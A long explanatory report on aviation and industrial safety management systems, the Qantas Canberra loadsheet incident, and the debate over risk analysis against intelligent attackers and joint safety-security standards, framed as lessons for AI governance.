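# Safety management systems when some incidents are deliberate: lessons from industry, shipping and medicine for AI governance

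## What is a safety management system, and what does it assume?

A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and learning from events. Airlines, airports, aircraft makers and air traffic services run such systems under international rules, and shipping companies run theirs under separate codes. Their designers mostly had accidents in mind, such as those caused by a worn part, a misread instrument or a tired crew. But an organisation that faces attackers or dishonest insiders also has to manage deliberate harm, often with the same staff and reporting forms. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in this position, since one event can be an accident to the developer and an attack to the victim. How much they can borrow from older industries depends on the assumptions behind the older methods.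 Aviation is a convenient place to look for these assumptions because its written rules are unusually explicit.

### Safety, security and the words for events

Safety here means protection against unintended harm, and security means protection against intentional harm. Engineers often make the same distinction. For example, Li and Hankin (2015) treat fires, floods and chemical explosions as safety issues and intentional attacks as security issues in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, a paper on industrial control systems.

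Many people do not distinguish safety from security. German has one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both ideas, and Spanish has *seguridad*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, also uses "safety" broadly. Its *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), scheduled to apply from 26 November 2026, defines safety as a state in which aviation risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". This definition does not mention intent, so taken literally it covers a hijacking as well as an engine fire. ICAO's definition of an accident is less consistent. It excludes injuries inflicted by other people, such as a stabbing in the cabin, but has no such exception for damage to the aircraft, so bomb damage would seem to count as an accident.

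ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident, and safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of what a hazard might lead to. An incident is an event, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safety. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Near misses matter because they can reveal weaknesses without loss of life, but only if somebody treats them as warnings, and often nobody does. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) reports a group of risk analysts' view that near misses "may masquerade as success". Managers see that nothing bad happened, conclude that the system works and look less hard for improvements.

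### The four components, and a near miss at Canberra

Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation divides a safety management system into four components. Under *safety policy, objectives and resources*, senior managers commit to safety in writing, name an accountable executive and a safety manager, and set out how staff report problems. They must also list the behaviour they will not accept and the circumstances in which they will not discipline anyone. *Safety risk management* means identifying hazards, assessing the risk from each and controlling it. *Safety assurance* covers measuring performance, checking that the controls work and managing the risks that come with change. *Safety promotion* is training and communication, including telling staff why a procedure has changed.

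The components take different amounts of time. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), policy and promotion in a US airline mostly establish structures and plans that then need little daily activity, and risk management largely extends the hazard analyses done when the regulator approved the aircraft and operation. This implies that most of the daily work is assurance.

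An incident on a Qantas flight shows how the parts fit together. *Passenger loading event involving Boeing 737-838, VH-XZK, Canberra Airport, Australian Capital Territory*, a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, describes what happened. On 1 December 2024, a Boeing 737 flying from Perth to Sydney diverted to Canberra because of storms. Seventeen passengers got off and 155 stayed on board for the short flight to Sydney. An airline employee had to create that flight in the computer system and meant to enter 73RA01, the code for the 737, but typed 71RA01, the code for the smaller Boeing 717. The 717 had 125 seats and no business class, so the software took all 11 business passengers off the flight and moved at least 40 others to standby.

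The employee noticed the slip almost immediately, but the entry had already locked, and the only person with permission to unlock it was off duty and away from home. Correcting the code did not restore the passengers to the record, which still omitted 51 people.

Several colleagues came close to catching this. The airport duty manager tried to restore the standby passengers, failed, and assumed that load control staff already knew. Load control staff spent about 35 minutes on figures they did not trust. They then issued the loadsheet, the document from which pilots calculate take-off speeds, because airport staff had confirmed the passenger number. About a minute later they found the mistake. A call to the captain's phone went unanswered, and the captain had turned off the company radio channel to avoid distraction. A gate agent believed that the cabin manager had overheard the warning and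 would pass it on. The aircraft took off 4,291 kg heavier than its pilots thought, at speeds 3 to 4 knots too low. The pilots had left enough margin for the error by using the full runway and leaving the headwind out of their calculation. They learned of the error a quarter of an hour later, in cruise.

The ATSB's findings fit ICAO's components fairly well, though the ATSB did not arrange them that way. Policy is what Qantas had written down beforehand, such as who contacts whom when a loadsheet is wrong. Risk management starts with the hazard, which here was software that automatically removes passengers when someone enters a smaller aircraft in the system, and leaves staff to restore them by hand. As a control, Qantas now requires airport staff to count heads whenever passenger figures disagree. It also planned to let load control staff send messages straight to the cockpit. Promotion consisted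 of briefings for Canberra staff on handovers and diversions.

Assurance applies twice in the Canberra case. The investigation showed which of the old controls had failed, and the airline then has to find out whether the new ones work. ICAO's Safety Management Manual, in a copy hosted by Uniting Aviation, tells organisations to verify new controls under operating conditions and describes a register for recording the hazard, the assessment and the action. The second check was still to come when the ATSB published its summary, *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025), which says that Qantas "will" introduce the direct messaging.

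Qantas already had a headcount rule for security reasons. Cabin crew had to count passengers before departure if staff could not account for everyone during boarding. The rule did not cover diversions where only some passengers get off. If it had, a count of 155 against a recorded 104 would probably have exposed the error. Li and Hankin list four ways safety and security can relate: one may depend on the other, strengthen it, conflict with it or have no bearing on it. In this case, a security measure would have strengthened safety.

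Most reports lead to a smaller response, without any outside investigator. Airbus' *The Success Stories of Reporting* describes a crew who reported fatigue after a night operation. The airline's fatigue committee discussed the report at its monthly meeting, assessed the risk and recommended a change. The airline then revised the roster.

### Just culture

Much of what investigators know about why the Canberra error happened came from the people who made it. Computer records can show that somebody entered the wrong code, but not that the employee knew the right aircraft and mistyped, or felt pressure to finish "as quickly as possible". The duty manager also described making an assumption that was wrong. People have little reason to offer such details if they expect to lose their jobs over them.

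Just culture is aviation's answer to this problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture in which nobody punishes front-line staff and others for what they do, decide or fail to do, as long as this is in keeping with their training and experience. The definition makes an exception for "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Somebody therefore has to decide whether a given unsafe act is protected (the tests for doing so come up later, with deliberate harm). Non-punitive reporting is narrower. It is a reporting channel with a promise, within stated limits, not to use a report to punish the person who made it.

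Trust matters even when reporting is compulsory. Under the regulation, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report listed events within 72 hours, but a regulator can compel a report much more easily than a candid one. *Just culture*, guidance from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, says that reports about a person's own actions often contain information that nobody would otherwise have obtained, and that how much they contain depends on the person's willingness to share it. The British aviation regulator, the CAA, adds that safety culture is vulnerable if staff see any disadvantage in reporting or expect nothing to happen as a result.

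Legal protections for reporting follow from this. In the European Union, the sole purpose of occurrence reporting is to prevent accidents, not to attribute blame, and the EU recognises that fear of self-incrimination may stop people from reporting. ICAO requires states to keep voluntary reports out of disciplinary, civil and criminal proceedings, and out of public view, unless a competent authority makes an exception. The authority can do so where the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime. It can also release a report when justice or safety requires it, if the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future reporting.

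Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, receives about 10,000 aviation reports in a normal year and says that all or nearly all of them concern unintentional events. This doesn't show how rare deliberate acts are, because people choose what to report, and someone who has broken a rule on purpose has less reason to report it. A separate team of experts assesses suspected intent or gross negligence, which can lead to a warning, the loss of a permit or a report to the police.

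### Four assumptions

These arrangements rest on at least four assumptions. ICAO does not list them, but they are visible in what its rules provide for and leave out. Later sections test each one against cases of deliberate harm.

The most basic assumption is that failures do not adapt to the defences. *Guidance on Hazards Identification* (Maragakis, Clark and colleagues, 2009), written for a European aviation working group, describes a hazard as a "dormant potential for harm". ICAO's online guide to its manual traces hazards to deficient design, technical function, human interfaces or interactions between systems, and to processes that have not kept up with a changing environment. All of these can change over time, but they do not change in order to get past a control. For example, once Qantas requires a headcount, typing errors do not become more common on flights where nobody counts. People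 do adjust to defences, as at Canberra, where several employees relied on someone further down the line to catch the problem. This can weaken a control, but the people adjusting are not trying to exploit the weakness.

A safety management system also assumes that staff share the organisation's goal. ICAO's rules on training and communication suit people who want the flight to arrive safely and need to know how to help. The Canberra employee, who raised the alarm within minutes of making the mistake, fits this assumption. Staff can disagree over workload or pay and still share the goal, but an employee who wants the harm to happen does not share it. That employee attends the same training and learns the same procedures as everyone else.

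A related assumption is that reporters have no reason to deceive. Just culture removes one such reason, the fear of punishment, which its supporters can fairly say is the usual one. The European Union's regulation withdraws protection from people who intentionally fail to report an event they were obliged to report. However, its preamble treats inaccurate data as a quality problem, to be addressed by setting minimum contents for each report and checking the data against the details first collected. These are sensible remedies for carelessness, but they are less effective against someone who tailors a false report to what the analyst will believe.

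Finally, the system assumes that publishing a lesson only helps. The ATSB's account of the Canberra flight includes the two aircraft codes, the text of the software's warning box and the fact that a single person could unlock the entry. Another airline with the same software can use all of these details. ICAO does restrict what states may disclose and asks them to remove identifying details, mainly on the grounds that careless use of reports would discourage people from making more of them. Its reasons do not include the possibility that a reader might use the details to cause harm.

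## Why do accident risk calculations fail against an attacker?

Engineers usually express the risk of an accident as its frequency multiplied by its consequence. An explosion expected once in 1,000 years that would kill ten people has a risk of 0.01 deaths a year. Most major accidents are too rare to count, so engineers work out their frequency from events they can count, such as how often the pressure in a vessel rises too far and how often a valve sticks. This method depends heavily on the assumption that failures do not adapt to the defences.

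### Layers that fail together

Engineers give a chemical plant several protective layers to stop a dangerous event from becoming an accident, such as an alarm that prompts an operator to act and an automatic shutdown. They call the dangerous event a "demand". If the layers fail independently, the accident frequency is the frequency of demands multiplied by each layer's probability of failing.

In an invented example, pressure rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, and each of two layers fails once in 100 demands. Accidents then cause 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years. If an attacker can reach both layers from one workstation, a single successful attack can disable both and raise the pressure. If somebody tries this 0.05 times a year and succeeds one time in five, attacks cause 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 explosions a year, or one per century, which is 1,000 times the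 accidental rate.

The engineers may have been right about their equipment, since each layer may still work on 99 demands out of 100 when nobody interferes. Better equipment would not help much. If each layer failed only once in 1,000 demands, accidental explosions would become a hundred times rarer, but explosions from attacks would be as frequent as before.

Accidents such as floods or power cuts can also disable several layers at once, and safety engineers look for such common causes. But a flood reaches two layers only if they happen to share a weak point, while an attacker searches for one. Serpanos, Khan and Shrobe (2018) point out in *Designing Safe and Secure Industrial Control Systems* that attackers create the conditions for accidents deliberately, whereas fault models assume that these conditions arise at random. In their example, a gas tank has a valve that opens when the measured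 pressure reaches a threshold. An attacker who feeds in a false low reading can keep the valve shut until the tank explodes, even though the valve and its controller both work.

An obvious fix is to add attacks to the calculation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*, describe cyber layer of protection analysis, which includes the probability of an attack in the equation for the layers. For the invented plant, the total would be 0.01001 explosions a year, nearly all of them from attacks. The owner could use this result to decide where to spend money, but only if the figures for attempted and successful attacks are about right. Engineers cannot test attackers as they can test a thousand valves of the same type. Serpanos and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can quantify the probability that someone will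 exploit a newly discovered vulnerability.

### Attackers who choose their target

Even a good estimate can go out of date as soon as the defender acts on it. In another invented example, a company has three sites, where an attack would succeed with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The company hardens the first site, lowering its probability to 0.1. If attackers pick a site at random, their average chance of success falls from 0.43 to 0.30. But an attacker who always picks the weakest site moves to one of the others, so the chance of success falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

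Against this second attacker, the company gained nothing more once the first site reached 0.4, so three quarters of the improvement was wasted. But the attacker has to know which site is weakest, and many attackers will know less. Their behaviour will fall somewhere between the two cases, and the company may not know where.

### The dispute over threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which infrastructure to protect from attack. Several of its methods used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss.

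Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, set out the main objections in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). The three factors are often correlated, the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and a defender cannot use the resulting scores to work out how best to divide a budget. The factors are correlated in the three-site example because hardening the first site reduces its vulnerability but raises the threat to the other two. A company that treats the threat as fixed will therefore overestimate the benefit. Cox recommended two-level optimisation instead, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best result after that response.

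Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), calling expected loss a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect. They have a point, since a probability can express uncertainty about what an attacker will do as well as about whether a part will fail. An official with a limited budget also has to favour some targets over others, and that choice relies on some view of what is likely, even if nobody writes it down.

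Cox replied with Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They argue that the defender's knowledge is the wrong basis for predicting what an attacker will do, because attackers act on their own knowledge, which can include the defender's analysis. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. One kind of attacker will avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting to fail, and will choose the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker learned it. An attacker who is unsure what would work might instead copy the experts' first choice, which would make the ranking correct even if the experts had chosen it at random.

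Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker will strike one of two ports. Both sides know that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at port A and 0.6 at port B, and that success at an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one port and cut deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget and cut deaths at either port to 200,000. An analyst using conventional methods would predict an attack on B and recommend concentrating there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.4 it would not, and the attacker goes to A instead. Splitting the budget then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B.

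If the attacker cannot learn anything useful in advance, splitting the defence saves 480,000 lives on average, while concentrating on B saves 540,000. A defender who wants to save the most lives on average should therefore split only if they think it at least 63% likely that the attacker can do the research. Brown and Cox distrust this kind of probability about an attacker, and suggest avoiding it by choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Across these two cases, the worst expected loss is 144,000 deaths for splitting and 180,000 for concentrating on B, so this rule favours splitting. The rule is reasonable for catastrophes, but it reflects a preference for caution, and a defender who follows it will sometimes save fewer lives on average.

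Past incidents can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox invent a record of about 2,100 attacks of two types. Some of the attackers belong to an elite group and the others are ordinary, but only the attackers know who belongs to which group.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
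| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with attack B, but the defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that A is the greater weakness. Attack A has the higher overall success rate because the elite group mostly used it. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. Eleven attacks would be weak evidence in real life, but a safety manager who ranks hazards by how often they appear in incident reports can make the same mistake.

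Ezell and a co-author objected in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The reply is logically correct, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads in practice, or whether the alternatives would do better with thousands of real targets. Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that expert forecasts were slightly less useful than random guesses, but he studied political events in general, not attacks on particular ports.

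A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had already taken a position between the two sides in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee found that threat, vulnerability and consequence were sound headings for organising information. But apart from the department's work on natural disasters, none of its methods was yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. For intelligent adversaries, the committee advised the department to consider alternatives to fixed probabilities, such as game theory or estimates that change as evidence comes in. It also recommended keeping the three-part framework, while taking full account of how complex each term is when applied to terrorism.

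The committee rejected combining terrorist attacks and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. By this reasoning, the total of 0.01001 explosions a year for the invented plant is not very helpful, because it adds a well-tested failure rate to a guess. The committee was more optimistic about comparing ways to spend money, since one investment in resilience might reduce several kinds of risk.

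### Methods that analyse accidents and attacks together

Separate analyses can miss cases where a defence against one kind of harm makes the other more likely. Sun and colleagues mention a luxury car that unlocks its doors after rolling over, which helps rescuers but makes a break-in easier. A security measure can also make a system less safe. Li and Hankin describe a hypothetical pipeline in which an attacker jams the connections that normally carry the shutdown command. A backup still shuts the pipeline down, until a security patch accidentally blocks the backup. An analyst who looked only at attacks might count this patch as a pure improvement.

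Several methods try to cover accidents and attacks in one analysis. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys fourteen, half of which combine fault trees with attack trees. A fault tree is a diagram with an accident at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. An attack tree has the same structure but starts from an attacker's goal. Rajesh Kumar and Mariëlle Stoelinga merged the two in 2017 as the *attack-fault tree*. For a drone, the top event might be a collision with a person. One branch leads down to a damaged rotor, and another to lost control messages, which an attacker can cause by flooding the network with traffic.

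At an OR gate in a fault tree, analysts calculate the chance that at least one cause occurs, but in an attack tree they take the highest probability, because they expect the attacker to choose the best option. For the three sites before hardening, the fault-tree rule gives 0.82, the chance that at least one of three independent attacks succeeds. The attack-tree rule gives 0.5, the chance that a single attacker succeeds at the weakest site. Analysts can also add profiles of attackers' skills and resources to estimate, for example, the likelihood of an attack within a given budget.

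Both kinds of tree assume that the events at the bottom are statistically independent. An analyst can still calculate the risk from the shared workstation in the invented plant correctly by drawing it as one event that causes both layers to fail, but only if the analyst knows about it.

Most tests of these trees have been small. Kolb and colleagues found a realistic, medium-sized study of an oil pipeline but no large ones, although many large studies cover safety or security alone. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically generated attack-fault trees for a quadcopter in the researchers' laboratory. The software found 77 known vulnerabilities linked to the hazard, and the largest tree had 1,845 nodes. The process took about 15 minutes, so speed is not a serious obstacle for a system of this size.

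The probabilities are less convincing. Pekaric and colleagues took them from a public scoring system that estimates whether anyone will exploit a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure, not whether somebody will attack this particular drone. The team left out attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand, and because inaccurate profiles could create a false sense of security. Nobody checked the figures against real attacks, but seven experts saw presentations of the method. Six rated it relevant or very relevant overall, and six were neutral on whether it was applicable. One said that many successful attacks go unrecorded and was sceptical about relying on "these calculated figures".

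The *cyber bow-tie*, which Houssein Abdo and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the likelihood of accidental failures separate from the likelihood of attacks. An ordinary bow-tie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and a tree of consequences on the right. The cyber version attaches attack trees to the causes. Analysts give each combination of causes two likelihood levels, one for safety and one for security. This fits the National Research Council's advice fairly well, because analysts don't combine a guess about attackers with a failure rate.

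Kolb and colleagues report that the bow-tie's developers tried it on a small case study of a chemical facility. They also point out that the diagram can show attacks leading to failures, but not failures opening the way to attacks. The standard diagram has no place for a burglar who sets off a fire alarm to release the door locks, using a safety measure as a way in.

William Young and Nancy Leveson's *STPA-Sec* extends a safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis and does not use probabilities. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process. They then look for control actions that would be dangerous if they came too early, too late or not at all. For the gas tank, leaving the valve shut at high pressure is dangerous. Analysts would ask what could cause this and consider both a broken sensor and a false reading from an attacker. They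 can therefore find the weakness without first estimating who might attack or how often.

The evidence on STPA-Sec is mixed. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), Wei and Madnick compared it with another joint method, CHASSIS, on over-the-air software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) reports that an earlier automotive case study found significant limitations in STPA-Sec. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) criticises the original method for giving no guidance on finding security causes and for leaving out losses unrelated to safety, which would include most thefts of data. A longer list of hazards is also useful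 only if analysts can decide which to fix first, and without probabilities they need some other way to choose.

*Consequence-driven engineering* starts with the worst outcomes. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed the best-known version. An organisation picks the few events that would harm it most, maps the systems involved and works out how a capable attacker could cause each event. It then changes the design so that the attack cannot have that result. The analysts assume that a determined attacker will get in, so they do not need to estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox favour similar reasoning, and describe US military analysts who test infrastructure against the worst attack an adversary could carry out.

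In the invented plant, the owner might add a mechanical relief valve that no computer can reach. If the valve fails once in 100 demands, explosions from attacks fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 a year. The valve makes these explosions a hundred times rarer even if the estimate of 0.05 attempts a year is badly wrong. It does the same for accidental explosions, so the owner can decide to buy it without knowing which kind is more likely.

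It is hard to test whether this approach prevents attacks. A trial at a willing company can show that staff can follow the steps, but such attacks are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Organisations also tend to go back to estimating probabilities when money is short, because one that can afford to prevent only three of ten intolerable outcomes has to choose among them. And many harms have no equivalent of a relief valve. For example, no mechanical device can limit what someone does with a confidential file once they have copied it.

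## How did safety and security engineers come together in industrial plants?

The relief valve in the invented plant is hard to attack because no computer can reach it. Much of the control equipment in older plants had the same advantage because it used relays (electrically operated switches) or compressed air. An engineer could find out why a valve had opened by following the wires. Anyone who wanted to cause an accident generally had to get inside the fence first, so safety engineers could leave deliberate attacks to the guards.

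Digital controls began to replace this equipment in the 1970s, but safety engineers continued to ignore attackers long afterwards. Menon and Vidalis write in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that these engineers commonly assumed that an "air gap" (having no connection to outside networks) or software written specially for their industry kept malicious people out.

Companies then connected their production systems to their business networks, which made plants easier to attack. Business departments wanted live production data to manage output better. *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites* (Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2022) points out that process-safety engineers often wanted the connection too, because live readings let them step in sooner when a process goes wrong.

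The old safety calculations assumed that failures were independent and random, that the system would not change much over time, and that the people using the controls were honest, as StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) point out in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*. In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders reached a plant's safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state. Afterwards, at least one manufacturer advised customers not to leave such systems permanently connected to the control network, which was a partial return to the air gap.

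### What the standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for both safety and security. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. Under both safety standards, engineers first analyse the hazards and decide which dangerous events need automatic protection. They give each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. They must then design, test, maintain and modify the equipment to meet that level until the plant retires it.

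IEC 62443 is a series of security standards, with separate parts for plant owners, service providers, system designers and component makers. The owner divides the plant's network into zones, controls the connections between them and gives each zone a target *security level*, also from 1 to 4. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft European amendment to the part on components, lists seven groups of requirements. They cover identifying users, limiting what users can do, protecting the system's integrity, keeping data confidential, restricting data flows, responding to events in time and keeping resources available.

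The safety standards took account of attackers gradually. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends analysing reasonably foreseeable security threats and refers engineers to IEC 62443 for guidance. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part made a security assessment compulsory, in addition to the hazard analysis. But StJohn-Green and Wetherill criticise it for not defining what kind of assessment is required, or when. They argue against a fixed schedule, because the discovery of a single vulnerability can make last month's assessment wrong. A company needs staff who can recognise when that has happened.

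The IEC's technical report IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It describes the question behind it as whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate system". It treats the safety and security risk assessments as distinct parts of a higher-level assessment, and includes a trade-off analysis and a table of terms that the two fields define differently. Because it is a technical report, a company can comply with both sets of standards without following it.

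Most of these documents are old or under revision. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still in force in late November 2026. Voting on the final text of a third edition of its first part closed on 13 November, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still sets security requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to other documents for the rest. But a draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, adds that if an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk, protective measures are "essential" in all relevant phases of the system's life.

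IEC 61511 has not changed as much. The set of documents that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment. The German standards body, DIN, lists a project called *Framework for safety and security*, begun in April 2025, that would give the joint guidance requirements as well as recommendations. An earlier IEC document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), set out requirements for coordinating the two fields throughout a system's life, but the IEC withdrew it in January 2025.

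The slow pace matters because companies tend to aim for certification. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, warn that a product can pass a safety standard while remaining open to attacks that would cause an accident. They tried a remedy on a system of remotely driven vehicles for an underground mine, first analysing hazards in the usual way under IEC 62061, the machinery standard, and then repeating the analysis with deliberate misuse included. The second time, they found hazards they had missed the first time. The same researchers did both analyses, knowing what they hoped to find, and they do not say how many hazards they added. But the result is plausible, since the usual method covers failures and foreseeable misuse but not sabotage.

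### Integrity levels and security levels

Both scales run from 1 to 4, but a SIL limits how often a safety function may fail when the plant needs it, while a security level describes the attacker that the system should resist. For example, suppose pressure rises dangerously once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year, and the owner will accept one explosion in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most 0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005 of the times it is needed, or one in 200, which falls within SIL 2.

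| Level | Safety integrity level: permitted failures, for functions that rarely have to act | Security level: what the system should resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems |
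| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, the same specialist skills and high motivation |

No formula converts between SILs and security levels. A shutdown that needs only SIL 1, because demands are rare, might still need security level 3 if a capable attacker could create a demand. TÜV Rheinland's *Cyber-security meets functional safety* calls security levels much more subjective than SILs and warns that an owner who sets them too high may pay for an overdesigned system.

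The owner's choice of which attacker to resist is subjective, but it has the advantage that nobody has to estimate how often that attacker will come. Hänninen and colleagues instead assigned safety integrity levels (SILs) to their attack-related hazards, which kept the analysis within the safety standard and let them rank everything on one scale. However, the method in IEC 62061 uses the expected rate and probability of each hazard, so somebody has to guess how often attackers will try.

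Besides the numbers in the table, higher SILs require more rigorous development and checking, partly because engineers cannot predict how many mistakes software will contain as they can predict how many valves will wear out. TÜV Rheinland notes that many of these practices also help against attackers, so a company can count them in a security assessment and spend its effort on the remaining gaps.

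### Where the two sides conflict

Menon and Vidalis list 20 points at which the usual practices of safety and security can conflict. They arrange them by stage of a system's life, from requirements through design to operation, with a further group on risk assessment. They compiled the taxonomy to alert engineers to possible conflicts and stress that not every system will have each one, so it does not show how common or serious each conflict is.

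Software updates are probably the most familiar case. Security staff want to install a patch quickly, because attackers may learn of the vulnerability it fixes. But safety engineers have to recheck any change to a safety-critical system, and more critical systems need more thorough checks. Waiting for those checks leaves a known vulnerability open, while patching at once means running software that nobody has tested with the plant's safety functions. In the earlier pipeline example, a patch blocked a backup shutdown. Even small changes, such as adding a program to the list of those allowed to run, raise the same problem.

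Access controls can also interfere with safety. Locking an account after several wrong passwords stops an intruder from guessing, but it can stop a frightened operator from responding to a runaway reaction. The locked computer entry at Canberra was a milder version of this problem. IEC 62443 deals with part of it by requiring that accounts needed for essential functions never lock, even temporarily. The plant then has to protect those accounts another way, such as by allowing their use only from a guarded control room.

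Safety and security also conflict over what a system should do when something goes wrong. In a power cut, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can get out, and a fail-secure door stays locked so that nobody can get in. Many industrial processes fail safe by stopping. An attacker who wants to halt production can therefore fake the conditions for a shutdown, and the safety system will respond as designed. Engineers often require two of three sensors to agree before a shutdown, so that one broken sensor cannot cause it. This helps less against an attacker who can falsify several readings over the network. Making the shutdown harder to trigger is risky, because it might then fail in a real emergency.

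Sometimes it is the security staff who want to stop a system. They often respond to an attack by switching off the affected computer and restoring a backup, or by isolating it for analysis. This can be dangerous if the computer is, say, keeping a reactor cool. Security staff may also prefer to let an attack continue for a while, to learn what the intruder is doing or to protect something more valuable, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue.

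Sharing safety information can create security risks even within a plant. Ylönen and colleagues give the example of maintenance shutdowns at nuclear plants, when staff should clearly mark safety-critical components so that nobody touches them by mistake. A saboteur could use the same labels to choose what to damage. Using fewer labels would make sabotage slightly harder but mistakes more likely, so a plant manager needs some view of which danger is greater to choose sensibly.

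Encryption is a less obvious source of conflict. In *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green describes security staff who want to encrypt the commands sent to equipment, while the safety team sees encryption as one more function that could fail and make the protection unavailable. StJohn-Green recommends treating such disputes like any other design trade-off, such as safety against cost, though sometimes the only answer is to change the wider design.

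Menon and Vidalis suggest handling conflicts between safety and security with *defence in depth*, meaning several overlapping protections. Engineers settle a conflict in favour of one, then add a layer to cover the weakness this leaves in the other. For example, a plant could delay a patch until engineers have tested it, and meanwhile block the network traffic that an attacker would need. This is sensible where a suitable extra layer exists, but each layer adds equipment that can fail or need patches. Menon and Vidalis left a case study for future work, so the suggestion remains untested in practice.

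### What researchers found at European chemical sites

The best evidence on how companies combine safety and security comes from a project on Seveso sites, which hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The European Union has more than 12,000 of them. The Seveso III Directive requires their operators to prevent major accidents and run a safety management system. It does not explicitly require them to manage safety and security together, although its general duty to identify major risks arguably includes cyberattacks.

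Researchers from Finland, Italy and the Netherlands worked on the project from 2019 to 2021. In *Integrated Management of Safety and Security Synergies in Seveso plants*, Ylönen, Nissilä and colleagues (2021) report 21 interviews in Finland and Italy: 11 with people from chemical companies and Seveso sites, five with regulators, three with industry confederations and two with a service company. The team tried hard to recruit interviewees in the Netherlands but failed. Ylönen and colleagues' 2022 article counts 23 interviews, including two more regulators, and adds the Netherlands. The two publications share most of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

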